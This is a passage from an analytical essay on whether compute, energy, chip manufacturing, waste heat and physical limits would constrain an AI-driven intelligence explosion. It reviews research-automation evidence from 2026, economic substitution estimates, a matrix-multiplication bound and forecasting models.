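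The same two changes became more valuable as companies trained larger models, without any further invention. Crediting the whole gain to growing research teams therefore overestimates what research alone can do. On fixed hardware, this source of progress would stop. Forethought's factor of 9/16 partly adjusts for such effects, but it comes from image recognition, and the adjustment may be too small for language models.

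The evidence for this explanation is thin, since Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated over more than five orders of magnitude from small experiments. The explanation is also incomplete. Epoch AI notes that models became considerably more capable over the preceding year although training computation grew little, and suggests that better data was the reason. AI developers now spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. If AI systems can create good practice tasks themselves, that kind of progress might continue on fixed hardware. But past models also learned from a huge stock of existing human writing, and making new data of similar value may tie up many of the chips that researchers need for other work.

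Epoch AI's author concludes that an explosion driven by software is less likely than it seemed before, though still possible.

### Can researchers replace computing power?

Even if good ideas remain plentiful, someone has to find out which ones work. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* says the main question is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. If they do, an AI company can run thousands of small tests, but otherwise each serious test needs a large share of the company's chips. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

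Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is above 1, enough research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power caps the pace of research, however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this into a growth equation:

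dA/dt = θAᵠF(K, L)ᵏ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is computing power for research, L is research labour and F combines K and L. The constant θ sets the overall pace, φ measures whether ideas get easier or harder to find, and k is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. Once AI does the research, L grows in proportion to A. If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + k is greater than 1, which is possible on existing evidence. If σ is below 1, F can't rise above a fixed value, so growth becomes explosive only if φ alone is greater than 1. But with φ that high, a constant number of human researchers would already produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

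They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. During that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying far more of it per employee, then computing power and researchers can easily replace each other. In the simplest version of the analysis, companies did respond this way, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

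Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that each large experiment became more expensive, even though computation became cheaper. When they count large experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

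The data are too poor to show which of these results is right. The companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and the estimate near zero depends on that assumption. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

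The result in favour of substitution is not entirely stable either. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers σ from 2.58 to 1.49. Calculating the price of computing differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call that result qualitatively similar, but it falls on the other side of the threshold in their theory.

### Erdil and Barnett's objection

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the sceptical case in a 2025 post for Epoch AI. Nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, so they looked at the rest of the economy. One study of American manufacturing estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If AI research is similar, they argued, an explosion driven by software would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

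Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs the argument and replies to it. The table uses the same formula, with computing power fixed and equal weight on both inputs. The middle column gives the pace of research with 900 times as much labour, Forethought's assumption for full automation, and the last column gives the pace with unlimited labour.

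| σ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's | 2 times today's |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 13 | 100 |
| 0.91 | 17 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 30 | no maximum |

With σ at 0.7, full automation achieves nearly all the possible speedup immediately. Progress then slows because ideas keep getting harder to find while the supply of experiments stays the same. With σ at 0.91, there is still plenty of room for research to speed up further. Whitfill and Wu's value of 0.89 would allow research about 300 times as fast as today's. Whether σ is slightly above or slightly below 1 therefore matters much less than the theory implies.

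Davidson, who wrote the Forethought reply, expects σ to be between 0.83 and 1. Davidson considers estimates from factories a poor guide because economists usually measure how factories respond within a few years to a change of perhaps a factor of two. Over longer periods, companies reorganize and σ tends towards 1. AI systems that think quickly might reorganize their own research in days or weeks. The factory estimates also describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. The median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one.

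Davidson also argues that the number of experiments would grow, because if training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Sceptics can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms do not increase the number of those. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving quickly over the past ten years, even though the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips.

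This last reply is weaker than it looks. If much of the measured progress came from using a few old ideas at larger scales, it would have continued even while a shortage of large experiments held back new ideas. On fixed hardware, those gains from scale would not be available to offset the shortage.

The objection about factories is more persuasive. A washing-machine plant has no equivalent of stopping a failing experiment early or testing an idea on a model a thousandth of the size. Researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* forecast thought they would progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. This is a guess about a modest change, but it suggests that they could make do with much less computing power.

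The two sides disagree more about the arguments than about the overall probability. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise by five orders of magnitude within a year on fixed hardware. A writer for Epoch AI puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%.

### A limit on multiplying matrices

A mathematical proof now limits how much better algorithms can speed up matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in neural networks. Matrices are tables of numbers, and the ordinary method for multiplying two that each have n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n²·⁸¹ operations, and by 2024 others had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected 2 to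 be achievable.

In October 2026, OpenAI proved that matrix multiplication methods with exponents as close to 9/4 as desired must exist, but did not construct them. On November 24, it released a proof that no method can have an exponent below 9/4, with the exponent formalized in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. A method with a lower exponent could be used to compress certain networks that check whether the words in a list are all different. Repeating the compression would make these networks smaller than another theorem allows.

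The proof also gives a minimum for each matrix size. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n⁹ᐟ⁴/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, that is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the ordinary method, so a better method could reduce the count by at most a factor of 2,000. The true minimum may be much higher. For two-by-two matrices, the formula gives a minimum of three multiplications, but the true minimum is seven, which Strassen's method achieves.

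The theorem applies to exact methods that work for all matrices, so a program can still approximate the answer or skip entries that are zero. It also doesn't limit how many matrices a network has to multiply. If a new training method lets a network learn the same skills from a hundredth of the data, training needs a hundredth of the multiplications, however much computation each one takes. Most of the gains on Davidson and Houlden's list are of this kind, so the theorem barely affects their ceiling.

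Methods that get close to 9/4 are also useless at the sizes AI needs. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructed one explicitly. The basic trick extracts the results of c + 2 polynomial multiplications from only c, at the price of making the polynomials slightly longer. By repeating it in many variables, Pass can get as close as desired to an exponent of

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

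With c at 10, this is 2.367, only slightly better than the 2024 record. With c at 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 only as c grows without limit. The construction becomes larger and more complicated as c increases. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning its fixed overheads are enormous.

Suppose a method takes C × n²·²⁵ operations. For matrices with 10,000 rows, it takes fewer operations than the ordinary method only if C is below 1,000. If C is a billion, the matrices must have more than a trillion rows, and therefore more than 10²⁴ numbers each, before the method saves any operations. The exponent describes growth for arbitrarily large matrices, but chip designers care about matrices with thousands or tens of thousands of rows.

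The history of the problem shows why expert opinion about limits should not be treated as proof. Most researchers guessed an exponent that turned out to be too low. For multiplying n-digit whole numbers, the expert guess may have been too high. Mathematicians widely believed that no method could take fewer than about n log n steps. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, considers a faster method from an AI-generated paper plausible, but has not checked most of the details.

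### How much AI sped up research in 2026

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, according to a company essay discussed in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026). People still chose which research problems to work on. Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 papers on AI systems that improve themselves or their work found that nearly all the systems improve against a fixed test, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. Improvement is stronger when the test is more reliable. This gives more reason to expect fast progress on tasks with checkable results than in choosing research directions.

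Anthropic's later figures are higher. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. The filing also said that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

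In November 2026, the evaluation organization METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on internal data from Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with research. Readers cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

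In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported that its own index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, did better than the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

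These reports can be reconciled. AI wrote most of the code at both companies, and at both, progress sped up far less than code output did. At Anthropic, code output rose 45-fold while the pace of progress doubled. Extra code is often worth less than the code engineers would have written anyway, and experiments and decisions may have held progress back. DeepMind's engineers were still involved in most changes, so the company may have automated less of the work than Anthropic did.

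METR's estimate is the best evidence so far that AI can noticeably speed up AI research, but it does not show the value of r. A one-time doubling of the pace looks the same at first as the start of a long acceleration. To tell them apart, researchers would need to observe several more doublings of software and see whether each takes less time than the last. Also, neither company's hardware stayed fixed. A cleaner test would give one research team a constant supply of chips for a year while AI took over more and more of its work.

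## How fast can chips, energy and factories be added?

Leading AI companies are all adding hardware. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2025. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects that spending to rise another 75% in 2026. Energy is the main limit on how far this expansion can go, because every chip needs power, while its speed depends on factories, power lines and money.

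### From AI's share of electricity to the whole Sun

Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and by nine more using all the energy the Sun gives off. They count the efficiency of chips separately, so this is really an estimate of how much more power AI could use. It multiplies three factors:

| Change | Increase |
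|---|---|
| AI's share of electricity rises from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30% | 100-fold |
| Solar power on Earth expands the total energy supply | 3,000-fold |
| Collectors in space capture the Sun's whole output | a billionfold |

The first factor is out of date. Davidson and colleagues assumed that data centres used 1–1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI 10–20% of that. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027* (2026). Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours, or 1.7%. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full load, including cooling and other equipment. Running at full load all year, they would use 263 terawatt-hours, or 0.9% of the world's electricity. Actual use was lower, because chips do not always run at full power and many of these were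 sold late in the year.

The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, while the total for all data centres rises from 485 to 950 terawatt-hours. Unless other data centres use less electricity over that period, the AI-focused ones can't have used more than about 230 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 0.8% of the world's electricity. A share of around 0.6% fits both sources. Reaching 20% from there would take about a 30-fold increase instead of a 100-fold one.

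The second factor, a 3,000-fold increase in electricity, is generous. The world's electricity supply averages 3.3 terawatts, and 3,000 times that is about 10 petawatts (10¹⁶ watts). Sunlight on the ground averages about 185 watts per square metre over day, night and all latitudes, so a panel that converts 20% of it delivers 37 watts per square metre. Generating 10 petawatts would require covering about half of the Earth's surface, oceans included, with such panels. Panels on all the land would supply about 1,700 times today's electricity, and panels on a tenth of it about 170 times. The factor of 3,000 is therefore close to a physical limit, and a society that wanted to keep its farms and forests would stop well short of it.

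The third factor is about right, since the Sun gives off 2.2 billion times as much energy as hits the Earth. But getting enough material for the collectors becomes a serious problem at this scale. If they weighed one kilogram per square metre, catching all the Sun's light at the Earth's distance would take almost four times the mass of the Moon. At a tenth of that distance, they would need a hundredth as much material but would have to survive much more intense heat.

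Multiplying the first two factors originally gave 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Davidson and colleagues rounded down to five. With the newer share of electricity, the product is 90,000, or almost exactly five orders of magnitude. If people were willing to cover only a tenth of the land with panels, it would fall to 3.7 orders of magnitude.

### Turning room into time

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, growth of five orders of magnitude would take 12.6 years (5/log₁₀ 2.5), and nine more orders would take another 22.6 years.

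This calculation underestimates how long the climb would take. The ceiling is a limit on power, but the 2.5-fold growth includes improvements in the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers also grew 2.5-fold a year, because each year companies used 1.6 times as many chips and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Removing the gains in energy efficiency, which Epoch AI estimates at about 40% a year, leaves power growing about 1.8-fold a year. The IEA's figures for growth in electricity use are lower still.

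| What grows | Growth per year | Five orders of magnitude | Nine more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold | 2.5-fold | 12.6 years | 22.6 years |
| The same, without efficiency gains | 1.8-fold | 20 | 36 |
| Electricity used by AI data centres in 2025 | 1.5-fold | 28 | 51 |
| The same, as projected to 2030 | 1.25-fold | 52 | 94 |

The rates differ partly because they cover different things. For example, the IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of the newest data centres built for AI more than tripled in 18 months, equivalent to more than doubling each year.

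A bigger problem is that AI's power use is growing so fast because AI is taking a larger share of the electricity the world already produces. That share can grow by about another factor of 30, which would take six years at 1.8-fold a year. After that, AI can use more power only if the world generates more. The IEA forecasts that global electricity demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, according to Changemakr Asia. At that pace, a 3,000-fold rise would take about 220 years.

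Spending faces a similar limit. A 75% increase would take the technology companies' capital spending to about $700 billion in 2026. If it kept growing at that annual rate, it would match the present output of the world economy in about nine years. So today's growth rate cannot last through five orders of magnitude unless the rest of the economy starts growing much faster too.

Growth in sales could speed up or slow down over the next few years. It has already slowed since 2023, when sales grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may be a lull between generations of chips. By July 2026, Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, its next generation. In the following months, the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled within a single quarter, according to Epoch AI's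 *Data Insights*. Demand is also strong, with Anthropic spending nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Growth in raw computing power may also understate growth in what the chips can do. Epoch AI calculates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

### What holds back construction in 2026

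An AI chip combines silicon that does the arithmetic with stacks of fast memory. Manufacturers join these parts on a shared base in a step called packaging. Epoch AI found that packaging and memory, not the supply of arithmetic silicon, limited production in 2025. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

The machines that print chips are a more distant limit. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, and it delivers only several dozen a year. For now, factories can make more AI chips by making fewer chips for phones and laptops. Once they have no more production to switch, chip output can grow only as fast as ASML and its suppliers can expand, unless each machine prints more or another company learns to build them.

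Electricity may be harder to get than chips. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* (November 2026) projects that data centres will use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) puts the spending at $4 trillion and calls power grids the real bottleneck. The outlook counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts, which is roughly Britain's peak demand and more than one and a half times what all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole grid now supplies at its peak, according to a Chinese news report on the outlook (东方财富网, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*, 2026).

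Some American developers have tried to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas-fired power stations, but this brings other delays. An AI data centre's load can swing by more than half its capacity within a second, and the IEA calculates that a reliable on-site supply needs 30–70% more generating capacity than the load. Gas turbines are also scarce after orders rose by 70% in 2025. About a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building, and the IEA thinks on-site gas might supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030.

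In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies in that position have to borrow or sell shares, so construction also depends on whether investors still expect AI to be profitable.

The IEA concludes that these shortages make the fastest scenarios to 2030 less likely, but that investment in relieving them could allow faster growth afterwards. That seems right, because none of the shortages is permanent. Companies can build memory factories or transformer plants within a few years, and high prices encourage them to. AI could help with designs and permits, but for now people still have to do the construction.

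### Factories that build factories

If robots could do that work too, growth would no longer depend on the number of workers. This is the chip production loop, which Davidson and colleagues think is the most likely of the three loops to speed up over time. Setting aside obstacles such as regulation and war, their report puts the chance that it could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 80%, compared with about 50% for software.

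They reason that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so the doubling time stays constant even if nobody invents anything. If the robots also improve their own design, each doubling takes less time than the last. Scarce raw materials could slow the doublings, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. Exponential growth is therefore fairly safe to expect once robots can do all the work. The case for rapid acceleration is weaker because it depends on how much the designs improve.

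An economy's accounts can be used to estimate roughly how quickly it could double in size. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from every other. In the 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it put everything it made back into production. Suppose $100 worth of factories, power stations and robots can produce $70 worth of new ones a year after replacing what wears out. If the new ones are all put to use as soon as they are built, the stock doubles in about a year.

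Binder finds that a fully automated economy using American methods from 2017 could double its output roughly every year. Allowing for construction delays, it would still double in well under two years. If people consumed half of its output, it would double every 20 months. Today's economies grow far more slowly because they consume about four fifths of their output and would lack the workers to staff extra factories.

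The calculation assumes AI that can do any cognitive work a person can, at a competitive cost, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. The expansion would also take time to get going, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. The incentive to build robots would be strong, because a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

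Many economists expect much less from AI. One widely cited analysis by a Nobel laureate put its contribution to US output at about 1% over ten years, which Binder criticizes for essentially assuming that AI stays at its 2023 level. On the more specific objections, Binder's replies vary in strength:

- **Raw materials.** Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would do little to slow growth. Cheap oil would run out after a severalfold expansion. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years.
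- **Work that robots can't do.** If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of them, because workers freed from the other tasks could help. This fails if the missing task takes rare skill. A million former drivers could not quickly learn to polish the mirrors in ASML's machines.
- **Regulation.** A country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them, so Binder expects somebody to say yes. That may be true in the long run, but it says little about the first ten years.

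Binder's method also misses some delays, because the tables record how much each industry buys but not how long it takes to learn to make more of something that only one company makes. An automated economy could double its steel output on schedule while still waiting for chip-printing machines.

AI computing power now doubles about every nine months, so an industrial explosion with a doubling time of one year would not make AI hardware grow faster at first. It would let fast growth continue once AI was using as much of the existing economy as it could. The table shows how much that matters for the 3,000-fold expansion of energy supply.

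| Growth in electricity supply | Time for a 3,000-fold rise |
|---|---|
| 3.7% a year | 220 years |
| Doubles every two years | 23 years |
| Doubles every year | 12 years |
| Doubles every week | 12 weeks |

Davidson and MacAskill take the last row seriously. Their paper *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for doubling times of a week and the limits natural resources might impose. They expect three phases: AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without human help, and finally factories build products atom by atom. The last phase needs something like Drexler's molecular factories, which nobody has built.

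Present technology takes far too much energy to build to grow at that pace. A square metre of solar panel supplies about 22 megajoules a week. An industry powered by such panels could double every week only if making each square metre, together with its share of the factories and robots, took no more than 32 megajoules, about the energy in a litre of petrol. Today's panels typically take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so making the panels alone takes more than 30 times that limit.

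Some living things can double faster than industry. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, can do so in a few days on sunlight. A reader commenting on *The industrial explosion*, a Forethought essay, proposes breeding vast numbers of fast-growing organisms like fruit flies and merging them into large biological robots that would build ordinary factories. No law of nature seems to forbid this, but nobody knows how to do any of it. So far, the case for weekly doubling rests only on an analogy with biology, while data about real industries support yearly doubling.

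### Waste heat

An industry running on nuclear power would not have to wait for solar panels to generate as much energy as it took to make them, but it would heat the planet. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the Earth's limited ability to shed heat will become AI's main bottleneck within decades.

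Solar panels and wind turbines divert energy that the Earth has already absorbed from the Sun and that would have become heat anyway. Coal, gas and uranium release stored energy, which adds to the heat the planet has to radiate into space. The planet can only radiate more heat by getting warmer.

Climate science gives a rough idea of how much more heat humanity could release for a given amount of warming. Doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, so each degree corresponds to roughly 1.3 watts per square metre, or 660 terawatts over the whole Earth. Humanity now releases a little under 20 terawatts, enough to warm the planet by a few hundredths of a degree.

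A nuclear power station releases about three joules of heat for every joule of electricity. Keeping the warming from this heat to one degree would limit nuclear electricity to about 220 terawatts, 67 times the world's current electricity use. Expanding the electricity supply 3,000-fold with nuclear power would release almost a quarter as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and would warm the planet by about 14°C even without the feedbacks that amplify climate change. The five orders of magnitude are available on Earth only if nearly all of the energy comes from sunlight.

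If AI ran entirely on nuclear power and its power use grew 1.8-fold a year, it would reach the one-degree mark in about 15 years. At the growth rate the IEA projects to 2030, it would take 40 years. Zhu and Zhu's "coming decades" is therefore a fair reading of the trend, but by then AI would be using 67 times as much electricity as the whole world uses now. Without an industrial explosion, a shortage of power stations would limit AI long before waste heat did.

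Solar power is slightly less thermodynamically safe than Zhu and Zhu claim, because a dark panel absorbs more light than the bright desert sand beneath it. If panels covered a tenth of the land and absorbed an extra 10% of the sunlight falling on them, they would add about 280 terawatts of heat while supplying 550 terawatts of electricity. That is only a sixth as much heat per joule of electricity as nuclear power adds, and panels over dark forest or ocean would add little or no heat.

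Zhu and Zhu also suggest that AI could offset its heat by cutting waste elsewhere, for example by planning better routes for the more than 40,000 large ships at sea. This would save fuel but barely raise the heat limit. Even if AI eliminated all the heat people release today, it would free less than 20 terawatts, or 3% of the added heat that one degree of warming allows.

For now, carbon dioxide matters far more than direct heat. Within about two months, the carbon dioxide from burning gas has trapped more heat than the flame released. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to rise by 70% by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*).

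### Data centres in orbit

Computers in space would not heat the Earth, and they could collect sunlight almost without interruption. But a vacuum insulates, so a machine in orbit can lose heat only by radiating it. Zhu and Zhu expect large clusters to need radiators covering several square kilometres. At 27°C, a surface radiates 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre needs at least a square kilometre of two-sided radiator. Even at 25% efficiency, its solar panels would need nearly three times that area. Cooling makes an orbital data centre bigger and heavier, but does not rule it out.

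Zhu and Zhu point out that rockets heat the Earth too, so an orbital data centre has to run long enough to make up for its launch. A large methane-fuelled rocket burns roughly ten kilograms of methane, or 500 megajoules, for each kilogram it puts into orbit. A satellite that supplies 50 watts per kilogram should make up for that in about four months.

Plans for data centres in orbit are far ahead of the hardware. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds rockets, has proposed building large ones. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 chip, and Google announced plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. An H100 draws 700 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre would use more than a million times as much power.

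In the next few years, orbital data centres could help only with the shortage of electricity on the ground. They need the same memory and packaging as any other data centre, and they also need rockets. Space becomes essential only for the last nine orders of magnitude, or 30 doublings. These would take 30 years at Binder's pace and 30 weeks at the fastest pace Davidson and MacAskill discuss. But spacecraft now take months to travel between planets, so an industry could double every week only if its factories were beside their raw materials.

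## How have forecasts used physical limits?

If a quantity doubles at a steady rate and physics sets its maximum, one can calculate when the doubling must stop. Physicists have published such calculations for Moore's law. AI forecasters usually assume a limit much lower than the physical one, or find that the limit hardly affects their results.

### Extending a trend to the ultimate limit

In October 2009 the physicist Lev Levitin estimated that computers would reach their quantum speed limit in 75 to 80 years if Moore's law continued. Levitin and Norman Margolus had proved the 1998 theorem, which limits a system's speed by its average energy. An older theorem limits speed by the spread of the system's energies, and every system must obey both. Levitin and Tommaso Toffoli had just extended the 1998 theorem in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (2009), where they proved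 that a system can reach the combined limit exactly only if the spread equals the average. Other systems can come arbitrarily close to it.

Levitin gave the estimate in a news story, Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009); the paper itself contains no date. According to the story, a perfect quantum computer would perform 10¹⁶ times as many operations a second as the fastest processors of the time, for the same energy. That increase requires 53 doublings, which take about 80 years at 18 months each, matching Levitin's figure. At two years each, the rate the story gives for Moore's law, they take 106 years. Switching between these two common versions of Moore's law therefore moves the date by 26 years, more than the 15 to 20 years that a thousandfold error in the physics would.

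Scott Aaronson, then a computer scientist at MIT, called the estimate extremely optimistic and doubted that Moore's law would last more than 20 years. Clock speeds had already stalled because of heat and leakage, which Levitin's equation leaves out.

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated a limit on computation over the whole future of the universe. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, most distant matter will eventually be out of reach. They imagined self-copying machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. The radiation loses energy as space stretches, and machines that travel more than halfway to the horizon can never send anything back. At most 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules could arrive. The accelerating expansion also means that a computer cannot cool below about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin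 without spending energy. At the Landauer limit for that temperature, the energy is enough to process 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, and they conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years.

That figure corresponds to 399 doublings of 18 months, the number needed to go from a single bit to 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. But the world's AI chips can already process roughly 10³⁴ bits a year, judging by how often an H100's transistors switch. Starting from there, reaching 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ would take about 430 years at 18 months per doubling, or 215 years at the nine months that AI computing power now takes to double.

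Moore's law would reach its limit even sooner than these dates. Within 200 years, machines could collect energy only from matter within 100 light years, because they would have to travel there and send the energy back. The calculation also assumes a temperature that the universe will take about a trillion years to cool to. A civilization that turned all the matter within 100 light years into energy, and used it at today's 2.7 kelvin, could process roughly 10⁷⁴ bits. Computing that grew at the pace of Moore's law would reach that total in about 200 years.

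These dates are of little use for forecasting the next decade. Ten years of doubling every 18 months multiplies computing power by about 100, or only two of the 16 orders of magnitude in Levitin's gap. The calculations show when growth would have to stop if nothing else stopped it first. They take the growth rate from historical trends such as Moore's law, which Lloyd calls "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature".

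Critics also object that these limits are too high to rule out anything that matters. Lloyd's figure for one kilogram implies that a computer with the mass of the Earth could perform 3 × 10⁷⁵ operations a second. Lowering that limit by ten orders of magnitude would not change any forecast, because nobody can name a task that AI could do with 10⁷⁵ operations a second but not with 10⁶⁵.

This objection is fair for limits that assume complete control over matter, but the Landauer limit still constrains some forecasts. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, a conventional computer drawing 20 watts can perform at most 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, enough for 6,000 human minds by Carlsmith's central estimate. Anyone who predicts a million such minds on a laptop must therefore assume reversible hardware, or software much more efficient than that estimate implies.

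### Ceilings inside forecasting models

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and when developers could afford it. Tom Davidson's 2023 model started from a similar estimate but added a feedback loop in which AI gradually takes over the research that improves chips and software. In both models, progress in hardware and software eventually levels off. Cotra's median date for AI that would transform the world was 2050, and Davidson's model predicted human-level AI around 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

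In forecasts of this kind, a ceiling matters mainly if it is close to the level AI needs to reach. Suppose human-level AI needs 10¹⁰ times today's effective compute, which grows tenfold a year. Without a ceiling, it arrives in ten years. If growth slows gradually towards a ceiling, as in a logistic curve, the delay is as follows:

| Height of the ceiling | Delay |
|---|---|
| 100 times the required level | less than 2 days |
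| 10 times | 17 days |
| 2 times | almost 4 months |
| Below the required level | human-level AI never arrives |

Growth rates have changed these forecasts far more than physical limits have. Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had assumed. With the newer data, the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier than before.

By contrast, the AI Futures Project's new model in December 2025 put the full automation of coding up to five years later than its previous model had. About two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before that point. Changes to other estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments each added about a year. The forecasters attributed none of the shift to a ceiling.

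Their model does have a ceiling, which they call the limits of intelligence. It slows progress somewhat but usually has little effect on how long AI takes to become superintelligent. One likely reason is that they define superintelligence relative to people. A superintelligent AI's lead over the best humans must be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, in virtually all cognitive tasks. A system can meet that definition long before it approaches the ceiling.

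Much more depends on how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments and learning from them, which the forecasters call research taste. Ignoring the ceiling, they calculated what would happen after full automation if only taste improved. With their median values, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time instead. A 2026 version also simulates the time needed to train new systems, which slows the rise to superintelligence somewhat.

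By contrast, the ceiling had a moderate effect in Davidson and Houlden's model, because they assumed that returns to research start falling as soon as software begins to approach it.

### Adding up the three loops

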